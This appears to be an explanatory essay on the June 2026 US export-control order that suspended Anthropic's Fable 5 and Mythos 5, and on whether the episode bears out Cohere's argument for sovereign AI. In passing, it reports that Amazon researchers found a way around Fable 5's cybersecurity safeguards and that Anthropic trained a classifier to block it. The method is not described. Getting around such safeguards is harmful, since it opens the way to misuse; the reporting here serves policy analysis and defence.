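# Did the June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models prove Cohere right about sovereign AI?

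## What happened to Anthropic's models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. Cohere, a Toronto company, sells AI as protection against such cut-offs, and its co-founder Nick Frosst had warned against building on technology that a single country could shut off. The Canadian news site BetaKit asked whether the order had proved the company right.

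### Models, weights and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training gives the developer a file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model.

Most customers of the leading American companies never hold a model's weights. They have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to machines that belong to the supplier or a cloud company. The supplier can cut them off at any moment by refusing those requests. In a private deployment, the supplier installs the model on machines the customer controls, sometimes with no internet connection (an "air-gapped" system). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download them under the terms of the licence. Fable 5 was a hosted product, available through Anthropic's own services or the clouds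 of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

An export control is a legal rule against sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons without government permission. Under the American "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A software engineer in California on a work visa is a foreign person under this rule, but U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents are not.

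### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a restricted programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic said in its launch post that Fable 5 was more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. It also said that separate AI systems, called classifiers, would detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

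Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The two sides also quarrelled over an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic had been sharing with selected organisations since April. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune reconstruction that draws partly on Washington Post reporting, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

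The immediate trigger was a discovery by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, of a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and he repeated it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

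Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1pm Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, with no detail about the threat. Both accounts could be partly true, but neither source is neutral. Anthropic received the written order at 5:21pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) from that night. Users had lost access by about 10pm.

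Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times.

That wording did not bar Americans from using Fable 5. They lost access because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Checking passports at login would not have been enough. Many companies had built Claude into internal tools and automated agents, and Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a foreign employee using such a tool would be using the controlled model indirectly. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick may have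 expected this result. In a post reproduced by the aggregator Backlist, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the ban meant the company could not offer the model, and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." That exchange rests on one reporter's account.

Every other Anthropic model stayed available, including Opus 4.8, so customers lost the best model they had but kept the second best. Axios reported in *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) that the abrupt change froze developers' automated work mid-task and that companies hurried to substitute rival models.

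### How access came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the talks stalled by the following Tuesday and then resumed, with co-founder Tom Brown meeting Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on Friday 26 June, when a second letter exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. It also reserved Lutnick's right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights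 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back more slowly for non-Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fullest account of the episode, reports that the company was still "coordinating" with the government over the wider group of domestic and international Glasswing partners, so not every foreign partner had regained the access it had on 11 June.

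### The legal instrument

Trade lawyers call a document like Lutnick's an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, uses such letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. BIS had used these letters mostly for computer chips. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China. Earlier letters typically concerned specific buyers who might be involved in weapons programmes, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no precedent for one that covered every foreign national.

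Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions that supported the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement that act, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

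The most basic doubt was whether hosted access is an export. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets text back, while the model's weights stay where they are. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told industry that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export law. Mayer Brown took the bill as evidence that legislators thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

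The department could reply that access does leak some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own system on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of this practice, known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would probably fail. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the essay argues, distillation should not make a model's answers one.

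The military-intelligence provision was also an awkward fit, because it concerns a set of named countries and the department used it against Canadians and Germans as well. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knew of no earlier case in which BIS had based a worldwide requirement on that worry. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act attaches to controls on emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not require one.

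Other objections were constitutional and political. EFF, a digital-rights group, compared the order with the government's earlier attempts to restrict the export of encryption software, which courts had treated as a free-speech issue. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cited President Trump's 2 June executive order on AI, signed ten days before the letter, which expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models.

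Lawyers disagreed about the letter's legal basis. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the authority was at least plausible. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights are clearly technology, and that some of a model's outputs, such as help with building a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology in their own right. His article came out on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The published text applied the licence requirement to the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs, which removes much of the support for his second argument. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground", and he seems to have the stronger argument on hosted access.

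The government's power to issue such an order again has not been tested in court. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In practice, though, Anthropic complied with the order in under five hours despite disagreeing with it.

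### The two sides' reasons

Lutnick's letter cited laws but didn't explain the order, though officials did so to reporters. One told Axios that the administration was alarmed by another company's claim to have broken through the model's safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the government turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. An official said the order singled out Anthropic because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. Kessler later denied that a phone call from Amazon had prompted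 the order, and said it resulted from the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that were already known. It then tested this claim and reported on 30 June that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tried could reproduce, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company argued that no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever get around, so a government that recalled models over findings this small would halt every frontier release. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

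Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but some outside opinion supports it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the administration that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that account is correct, the center's view is the most awkward of these for Lutnick, who heads the department.

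The government's case looks stronger if officials were worried about Mythos itself, both its hacking ability and the growing number of people who could use it, and the Amazon report triggered a step that some of them already wanted. The reported pressure from the National Security Agency before 9 June fits that reading, as does the dispute over the Korean firm. But an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

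### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding work. In the letter that ended the controls, which Reuters saw and DW reported, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also committed to looking for and dealing with security risks, working with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and reporting malicious activity.

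Anthropic's own list is more specific, and its most important item is early government access. When a new model materially advances AI capabilities relevant to national security, designated government partners will receive the model and its safeguards before broad release and can run their own tests alongside Anthropic engineers. The company also promised to notify the government quickly of significant bypasses and misuse, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

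Some of this continued existing practice. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and government testers had probed Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had known of the planned 9 June release and had not objected. Early access did not protect Fable 5 from the ban, so customers have little reason to think that more of it would guarantee the next model's availability.

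The executive order of 2 June provides for a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government up to 30 days before release. But Kessler warned the House committee that developers who stay outside the process can expect trouble, saying his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread. HSF Kramer asked how voluntary the review could be after what had happened to Anthropic. In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the department's right to reimpose the restrictions.

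## What did Frosst claim, and what argument does it make?

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. Gomez, now its chief executive, had worked on the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Frosst had been the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's first hire at Google's Toronto lab. Frosst told The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, that Cohere was the only major AI provider to sell exclusively to businesses and governments. Cohere offers them language models and a platform called North, where staff can hand routine tasks to AI agents. Its customers include the Royal Bank of Canada.

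Cohere's sovereignty pitch rests on private deployment. Once the model is installed, Cohere does not see customers' prompts or the model's responses. Customers can run the system without an internet connection, or "up in the Arctic if they want", as Frosst told Canadian civil servants in the Canada School of Public Service's *GC Data Conference 2026 Fireside Chat* (2026).

### The remark and its date

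The question about the ban comes from BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*, its page for a podcast interview with Frosst. He said that if all your technology comes from one country, and that country decides every so often to cut you off, "that's not a foundation you can build on." BetaKit recorded the interview during Toronto Tech Week, before the news broke, and released it after the order. CEOInterviews' *Nick Frosst on sovereignty*, a page of quotations, dates a panel he joined at the same event to 27 May, about two weeks before Lutnick's letter. Frosst was warning about something that might happen, and the interview does not show whether he thought the order had confirmed his warning.

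On the panel, Frosst also said he wanted AI that is open, runs on the customer's own premises and "can't be shut off by whoever made the model", according to CEOInterviews' *Nick Frosst on AI*.

Read literally, Frosst's podcast remark warns against relying on any single country, including Canada, so it isn't by itself an argument for buying from Cohere. A German hospital that bought all its AI from a Toronto company would be ignoring his advice as much as one that bought it all from a San Francisco company. The panel remark supplies the missing step, which is that a customer with a working copy of the model doesn't need the supplier, or the supplier's government, to keep granting access. Cohere's case therefore depends more on how it delivers its models than on where it is based.

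### What the founders mean by sovereign AI

Frosst told the civil servants that when people say "sovereignty", he substitutes "autonomy or agency". He asks whether countries, companies and individuals are in control of what is happening to them.

On this definition, a user can have sovereign AI without a domestic supplier. A Canadian bank that downloads an American open-weight model and runs it on its own servers controls that model, at least until it wants a newer one. The definition also doesn't address conflicts between the levels. If nobody outside the bank can switch off its model, the Canadian government can't either. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) found this tension across the industry in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, with technology companies selling sovereignty to governments as control over AI and to businesses as protection from government control.

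Frosst doesn't think sovereignty requires a country to make everything itself. Speaking in June to trainees at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, he compared AI with Canada's nuclear industry. A power plant can use imported components and still operate under domestic oversight. He wanted a similar arrangement for AI, with a range of suppliers under local control. This account comes from *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* (Romanska, 2026), which paraphrases the comparison rather than quoting it.

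The comparison separates depending on a supplier to keep a system running from depending on it for newer versions. If a foreign supplier stops selling parts, a power plant keeps running until something wears out, so its operators have time to find a replacement. Users of a hosted model lose access at once, as Fable 5's customers did. A power plant's electricity is also as good in its tenth year as in its first, but a language model falls behind its competitors within months. A country that kept its current models but could get no new ones would therefore have a working system that lost value quickly.

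Gomez gave a more exact account five days after the order. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, complained that governments and companies often treat sovereignty as branding, and he proposed three tests of whether a customer really has it:

- Control of the model. The customer can adapt the model to its own language and needs, and decides how and when to update it.
- Control of the data. The infrastructure is inside the country, and no outside company can reach the software or hardware remotely.
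- The ability to keep running. The customer can move the same system to another cloud or to its own machines, and can carry on if outside services shut down.

Fable 5 failed at least two of these. Its customers could not keep it running after 12 June, and they had no say over the new safeguards it came back with. On data, Gomez wrote that storing information in a regional data centre guarantees nothing, and the order supports his point. A Canadian insurer that kept every record in Montreal would still have lost Fable 5 that Friday evening, because the order restricted access to the model regardless of where customers stored their files.

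Gomez is less consistent about how much a country must own. In *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026), he said that "you need to fully control it" and that every country needs a domestic company to run its AI infrastructure. In the same interview, he accepted that most countries will never own every layer, from chips to models, and will need partners for some. This second position is closer to Frosst's power plant example and much easier to defend.

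### Looser and stricter definitions

Other people use "sovereign AI" for anything from keeping data at home to building frontier models from scratch. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) repeats some useful distinctions from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Data sovereignty concerns which country's law applies to personal and government data. Cloud sovereignty concerns where the computers are and who has access to them. Sovereign AI is the broader ability to govern important AI systems under national law while keeping enough practical control over data, computing power, models and safety measures.

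Canadian politicians have often accepted a weaker standard of sovereignty. The BetaKit opinion piece *What Canada's AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty* gives the example of AI minister Evan Solomon, who described the Finnish company Nokia's expansion in Ottawa as sovereign AI in practice and stressed its Canadian jobs and research. The article objects that jobs and buildings in Canada do not determine who holds the encryption keys, who can log in as an administrator or which country's courts can give the operator orders.

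The federal civil service had already taken a stricter view of its own computer systems. The Government of Canada's *Digital Sovereignty*, a policy paper from November 2025, defines digital sovereignty as the government's ability to act autonomously over its digital assets, wherever the technology is developed or hosted. It warns that neither a Canadian supplier nor storage in Canada guarantees that foreign courts can't reach the data. Seven months before the June order, it also listed export controls among the foreign measures that could interrupt access to software and updates. The paper calls complete digital sovereignty impossible, which fits Frosst's comparison better than Gomez's demand for full control.

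Academic writers also tend to treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes it as a function of several things a country can invest in, including data, computing infrastructure and control over models. These complement one another, so spending on models achieves little if the country lacks data or computers. A government that bought a model it could run forever, but only rented the machines to run it on, would gain less sovereignty than it seemed to.

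Some definitions are stricter than Cohere's. Nvidia, the American AI chipmaker, defines sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A country that only installs a finished Cohere model would not meet that definition. The European Union is drafting a law with four tiers of sovereignty. Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*, reports that the highest tier requires EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals and independence from the law of other countries. A German ministry could run a Cohere model on its own machines, pass all three of Gomez's tests and perhaps still miss that tier. Cohere is merging with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, but Cohere's existing shareholders will own about 90% of the merged company.

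Yew and colleagues, whose analysis includes Cohere's materials, warn that private companies may come to define sovereignty on their own terms. Nvidia's definition suits a company that sells the equipment for national data centres. Gomez's tests likewise suit a company that sells private deployment, and they leave out who owns the supplier and how good the model is. The tests are still reasonable for a customer worried about a cut-off, but they don't cover everything a government might want from sovereignty.

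Buyers seem unsure what sovereign AI means. *Most Canadian execs say sovereign AI is important* (Nichols, 2026) describes a survey that Cohere commissioned from the analyst firm IDC. It covered 508 people who choose AI products for large companies in Canada, the United States, Britain and Germany. More than half of the executives called sovereign AI a priority, but a third of respondents had difficulty describing it. Only 10% of Canadian organisations reported a high awareness of the concept. IDC's definition includes the "underlying technology foundations" that AI systems depend on, so the survey used a more demanding standard than the three tests from Cohere's chief executive.

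### The argument in five premises

Neither founder has set out the case for Cohere as a formal argument. Put together from their statements, it needs five premises.

1. The United States can cut foreign users off from American AI, and will do so again. Frosst spoke of a country that shuts off access "every now and again", which implies a pattern. The June order was one case.
2. Cohere's way of delivering models removes that risk. The company says customers who run its products on their own infrastructure face "no risk of external shutdown or remote override", in a blog post by Cohere about the IDC survey. This is a claim about engineering and also about law, because a government can sometimes forbid a customer to use software that it cannot physically switch off.
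3. Cohere does not carry the same dependence itself. If it needed American chips, cloud companies or money to keep producing models, Washington could put pressure on its customers indirectly. Frosst has answered one part of this worry, saying that foreign investment has not made the company any less sovereign.
4. Cohere's models are good enough for the work. Frosst does not claim that they match the largest American models at everything. He told The Peak that Cohere concentrates on what large organisations need, such as many languages, industry vocabulary and efficient operation, while others burn cash in pursuit of artificial general intelligence. A bank that wants summaries of its contracts may lose nothing by choosing Cohere, but a security team that relied on Fable 5 to find software flaws might lose a great deal.
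5. No cheaper protection does as well. A customer could instead keep accounts with several suppliers, hold a free open-weight model in reserve, or rely on a contract or treaty that guarantees access. The founders have said least about this premise. Cohere has itself released open-weight models, and Frosst describes that as a bet that the company's value lies in its deployment, agent and search software more than in the model alone. If he is right about that, some customers could have the protection without paying Cohere for it.

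The consequences for customers depend on which premise is false. If the United States never issued another such order, customers would have paid for protection they didn't need, though some would still think it worth the price. If private deployment did not work as described, they would have paid for protection that failed when they needed it.

### Three possible conclusions

The claim that the ban proved Cohere right could mean any of three things, each of which requires more evidence than the one before.

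The most modest claim is that relying on one country for AI is a risk. It depends only on the premise about American behaviour, and even a small chance of a sudden cut-off is enough to support it. Many people who don't want to buy from Cohere accept it. Lowey (2026), in *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*, reports on technology and policy experts who traced the push for sovereignty to a tense geopolitical climate and thought Canada could address its concerns without building and owning all the technology.

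A stronger conclusion is that critical users, such as hospitals, armies and tax offices, need a model they control. This holds only if private deployment works and some model that can run privately is good enough. The model need not be Cohere's or Canadian. The conclusion also doesn't apply to most users, since a company that drafts marketing copy with Claude can put up with 18 days on its second-best model.

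The most ambitious is that these users should buy from Cohere, or that governments should fund it as a national champion, a domestic company that the state backs with money, contracts or policy. The five premises don't quite establish this. If control comes from holding the model, the supplier's nationality shouldn't matter, so the argument needs a further reason to prefer a domestic supplier. Abdi Aidid, a law professor at the University of Toronto who shared the civil-service panel with Frosst, said that Cohere answers to Canadian institutions. Frosst's own reason was that the American government bought American technology from the start, and that those purchases helped create the cycle of customers, investors and engineers that built Silicon Valley. He thought Canada could start a similar cycle by buying Canadian, though he added that he was no expert in running a government.

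Gomez wants democracies to concentrate their money on a few champions. "We have to back champions and not spread our bets," he told Nolan. He also told her that computer scientists learn early not to build a system with a single point of failure, one part whose loss stops everything. The two pieces of advice are compatible if each country backs one company and the world ends up with more suppliers, but a country that came to rely on its champion alone would have a new single point of failure at home.

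Jaxson Khan, a fellow at the University of Toronto's Munk School, agreed with some parts of this case but not others. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, he defined sovereignty as freedom from coercion, which means having options if someone turns off a key tool. He thought Canada should build its own data centres first but buy the best AI models from any country, because the best models improve faster than governments can make purchases. He made an exception for sensitive data and critical infrastructure. He also wanted Ottawa to keep backing Cohere because he saw a risk in having no national AI company, which is an industrial policy argument that doesn't depend on the June order.

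In an earlier Policy Options article, from late 2025, Canadian academics Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart were more alarmed about the United States than Frosst is, describing it as an increasingly authoritarian country that threatens Canada's economy and autonomy. They still opposed Ottawa's $240 million deal with Cohere and wanted a skilled public service with no ties to a for-profit technology company. These views are consistent, so even strong proof that American AI is unreliable would not by itself show that governments should buy from Cohere.

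### The founders' commercial interest

Frosst and Gomez profit if people believe them. Cohere reported a "huge" number of enquiries within days of the order (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). In October the Canadian government took a stake in the company as part of a financing round that Cohere said could reach $7 billion (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). Frosst has also supported requiring Canadian pension funds to invest in Canadian companies. Tusikov and Haggart saw a conflict of interest in letting Cohere help decide where the public service should use AI, since Cohere sells AI.

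Cohere's commercial interest in the argument does not make it wrong. Lutnick's letter exists regardless of who benefits from it, and engineers can check for themselves whether a model runs on a disconnected computer. The founders also held their position before the order. Cohere's *Navigating the global push for sovereign AI* (2025) promoted the company's approach nearly a year earlier, although Cohere had the same commercial reasons to do so then.

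Cohere's commercial interest is a reason to check particular claims closely. It matters least for the warning about dependence, which people with nothing to sell have also given, and most for the advice to buy from Cohere or fund it. The promise of "no risk" of shutdown also deserves scrutiny, because it is absolute and comes from the seller. A customer could test part of that promise before signing by disconnecting the machines from the internet and checking whether the model still works a month later.

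## Did the order show that American AI is an unreliable foundation?

The first premise of Cohere's case is that the United States can cut foreign users off from American AI and will do so again. The June order proved that the United States can, since Anthropic obeyed within hours and no court stopped the order. But one event can't settle the prediction that it will happen again.

### A familiar worry comes true

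Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, cites official figures showing that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. Trump's tariffs and his demand that Denmark surrender Greenland had already made Europeans uneasy about depending on the United States. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that this dependence was "something that we have always known, but never really felt". The order did not make Europe more dependent, but people now knew what a cut-off was like.

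Rupak Chattopadhyay, who runs the Forum of Federations in Ottawa, went further the day after the order. His *The Lesson for Canada in the Anthropic Ban* (2026) argued that even trusted allies could no longer assume they would keep their access once American security officials stepped in. Two episodes support him. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain then asked for an exemption and Washington refused, as DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports. Britain could have expected special treatment if any ally could, because it belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that also includes Canada and the United States.

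Foreign customers had no obvious way to appeal. Commerce had addressed its letter to Anthropic, and a bank in Dublin that had lost Fable 5 had no part in the talks to restore access.

### What allied politicians concluded

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters in Ireland on 14 June that the situation could arise from "over-reliance on certain models", and that it would be a mistake to accept it and fail to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He blamed nobody, but objected to depending on too few models. This is close to the literal meaning of Frosst's remark, and addressing that concern doesn't require the replacement to be Canadian.

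French President Emmanuel Macron threatened the companies with lost sales. "We won't buy any models made by these companies" if someone can switch them off overnight, he said that week. Two other French politicians talked about national dependence. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI with electricity and the internet, and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the presidency in 2027, called the order a "wake-up call" for any nation that relies on others for its technology.

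Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can cut off. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The economist Clemens Fuest, who heads Germany's ifo Institute, called for more data centres, chip factories and energy supply. He put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

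In Britain, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat criticised his own country instead, arguing that it had put safety rules ahead of building competitive AI. Another MP, Al Carns, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Few hospitals can have depended on a model that was three days old, so his example works better as a warning about the future. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi sought more American AI, asking the G7 summit for "broad and inclusive" access to American models.

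These reactions show how much trust the United States lost over the order, but not how likely Washington is to issue another. Some of the speakers also had reason to exaggerate the order's significance, since they already wanted Europe to spend more on technology.

### The request to OpenAI

Within two weeks, evidence emerged that the problem went beyond Anthropic. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

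OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to an internal memo reported by The Decoder. The company described the arrangement as voluntary, though Altman wrote on X that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model to the general public on 9 July, after what the company called a green light from the government.

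This may not have been entirely voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that refused a government request, so the June order worked as a threat to everyone else. The think tank opposes the administration on most issues, but its inference is reasonable.

Even so, a delay does much less damage than a withdrawal. Nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6 before its release, so no customer's software stopped working. The public waited 13 days for the model, and American companies outside the approved group waited as long as foreign ones. The episode shows that Washington was prepared to intervene with a second company, but it isn't a second case of the cut-off Frosst described.

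### Was the loss too small to matter?

The ban lasted eighteen days, or 4.9% of a year, and affected two models that had been out for three days. Customers of every other American model lost nothing. Fable 5's users were mostly still trying it out. Anthropic had planned to include the new models in its paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*.

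One reply is that nobody knew on 12 June that the ban would last 18 days. A software company deciding that weekend whether to rebuild its product around a rival model had to plan for a permanent loss. An 18-day outage also falls short of the standards businesses set for suppliers. A promise of 99.9% availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, and Fable 5 was unavailable for about 430 hours. That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because its customers could still use Opus 4.8.

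The timing also limited the damage. A similar order a year after a model's release would do more harm, because customers would have trained staff on the model and built products around it. But the government's stated concern was with unusually capable models, and competitors have usually caught up with a model within a year. Such an order is therefore most likely in the first weeks or months after a leading model's release.

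This objection holds for most users. A company that had built its systems on Opus 4.8 had a good foundation throughout June. But the objection fails for users who need the best model as soon as it exists, such as security teams trying to find flaws before attackers do.

### Foreign users or everyone?

Americans lost Fable 5 as well, which suggests that the problem was erratic regulation more than hostility to foreigners. Chatham House complained mainly about volatility, saying that the frequent reversals confused markets and weakened cooperation on security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision followed no formal test and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. On this view, the remedy is a better American law. An article in War on the Rocks calls for a formal review body of the kind that the 2 June executive order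 deliberately avoided creating.

This argument has considerable merit, and the handling of GPT-5.6 supports it. But the June order was about nationality, and a company that learned to check its users' citizenship could obey the next one by cutting off only foreigners. American institutions also regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did.

American legislation would help foreign customers by making decisions more predictable. But it could also write the preference for Americans into law, and Canadian customers can't vote for the legislators who would draft it.

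If the danger is erratic regulation, Cohere's customers could face it too. Chattopadhyay, who wants Canada to develop its own AI, accepts that any government with legal power over a frontier developer might do what the US government did. Moving from an American supplier to a Canadian one would then exchange one regulator for another. Canada's may well be less erratic, but that is a judgement about Canadian politics.

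### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

Another explanation is that the order was specific to Anthropic. During a dispute with the company over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon had threatened to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic was also the first American company to receive the "supply-chain risk" label. It sued, and the case was still in court in August. On 5 June, a week before the order, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology.

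Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the reported weakness (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If those reports were accurate, hacking ability alone doesn't explain the order, although an official told reporters that no rival had reached Mythos's level.

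Anthropic's relationship with Washington was less hostile than this suggests. Chatham House says the company's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. Trump said after the G7 summit that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI still thought Washington had made a public example of Anthropic to show what it could do to any AI company.

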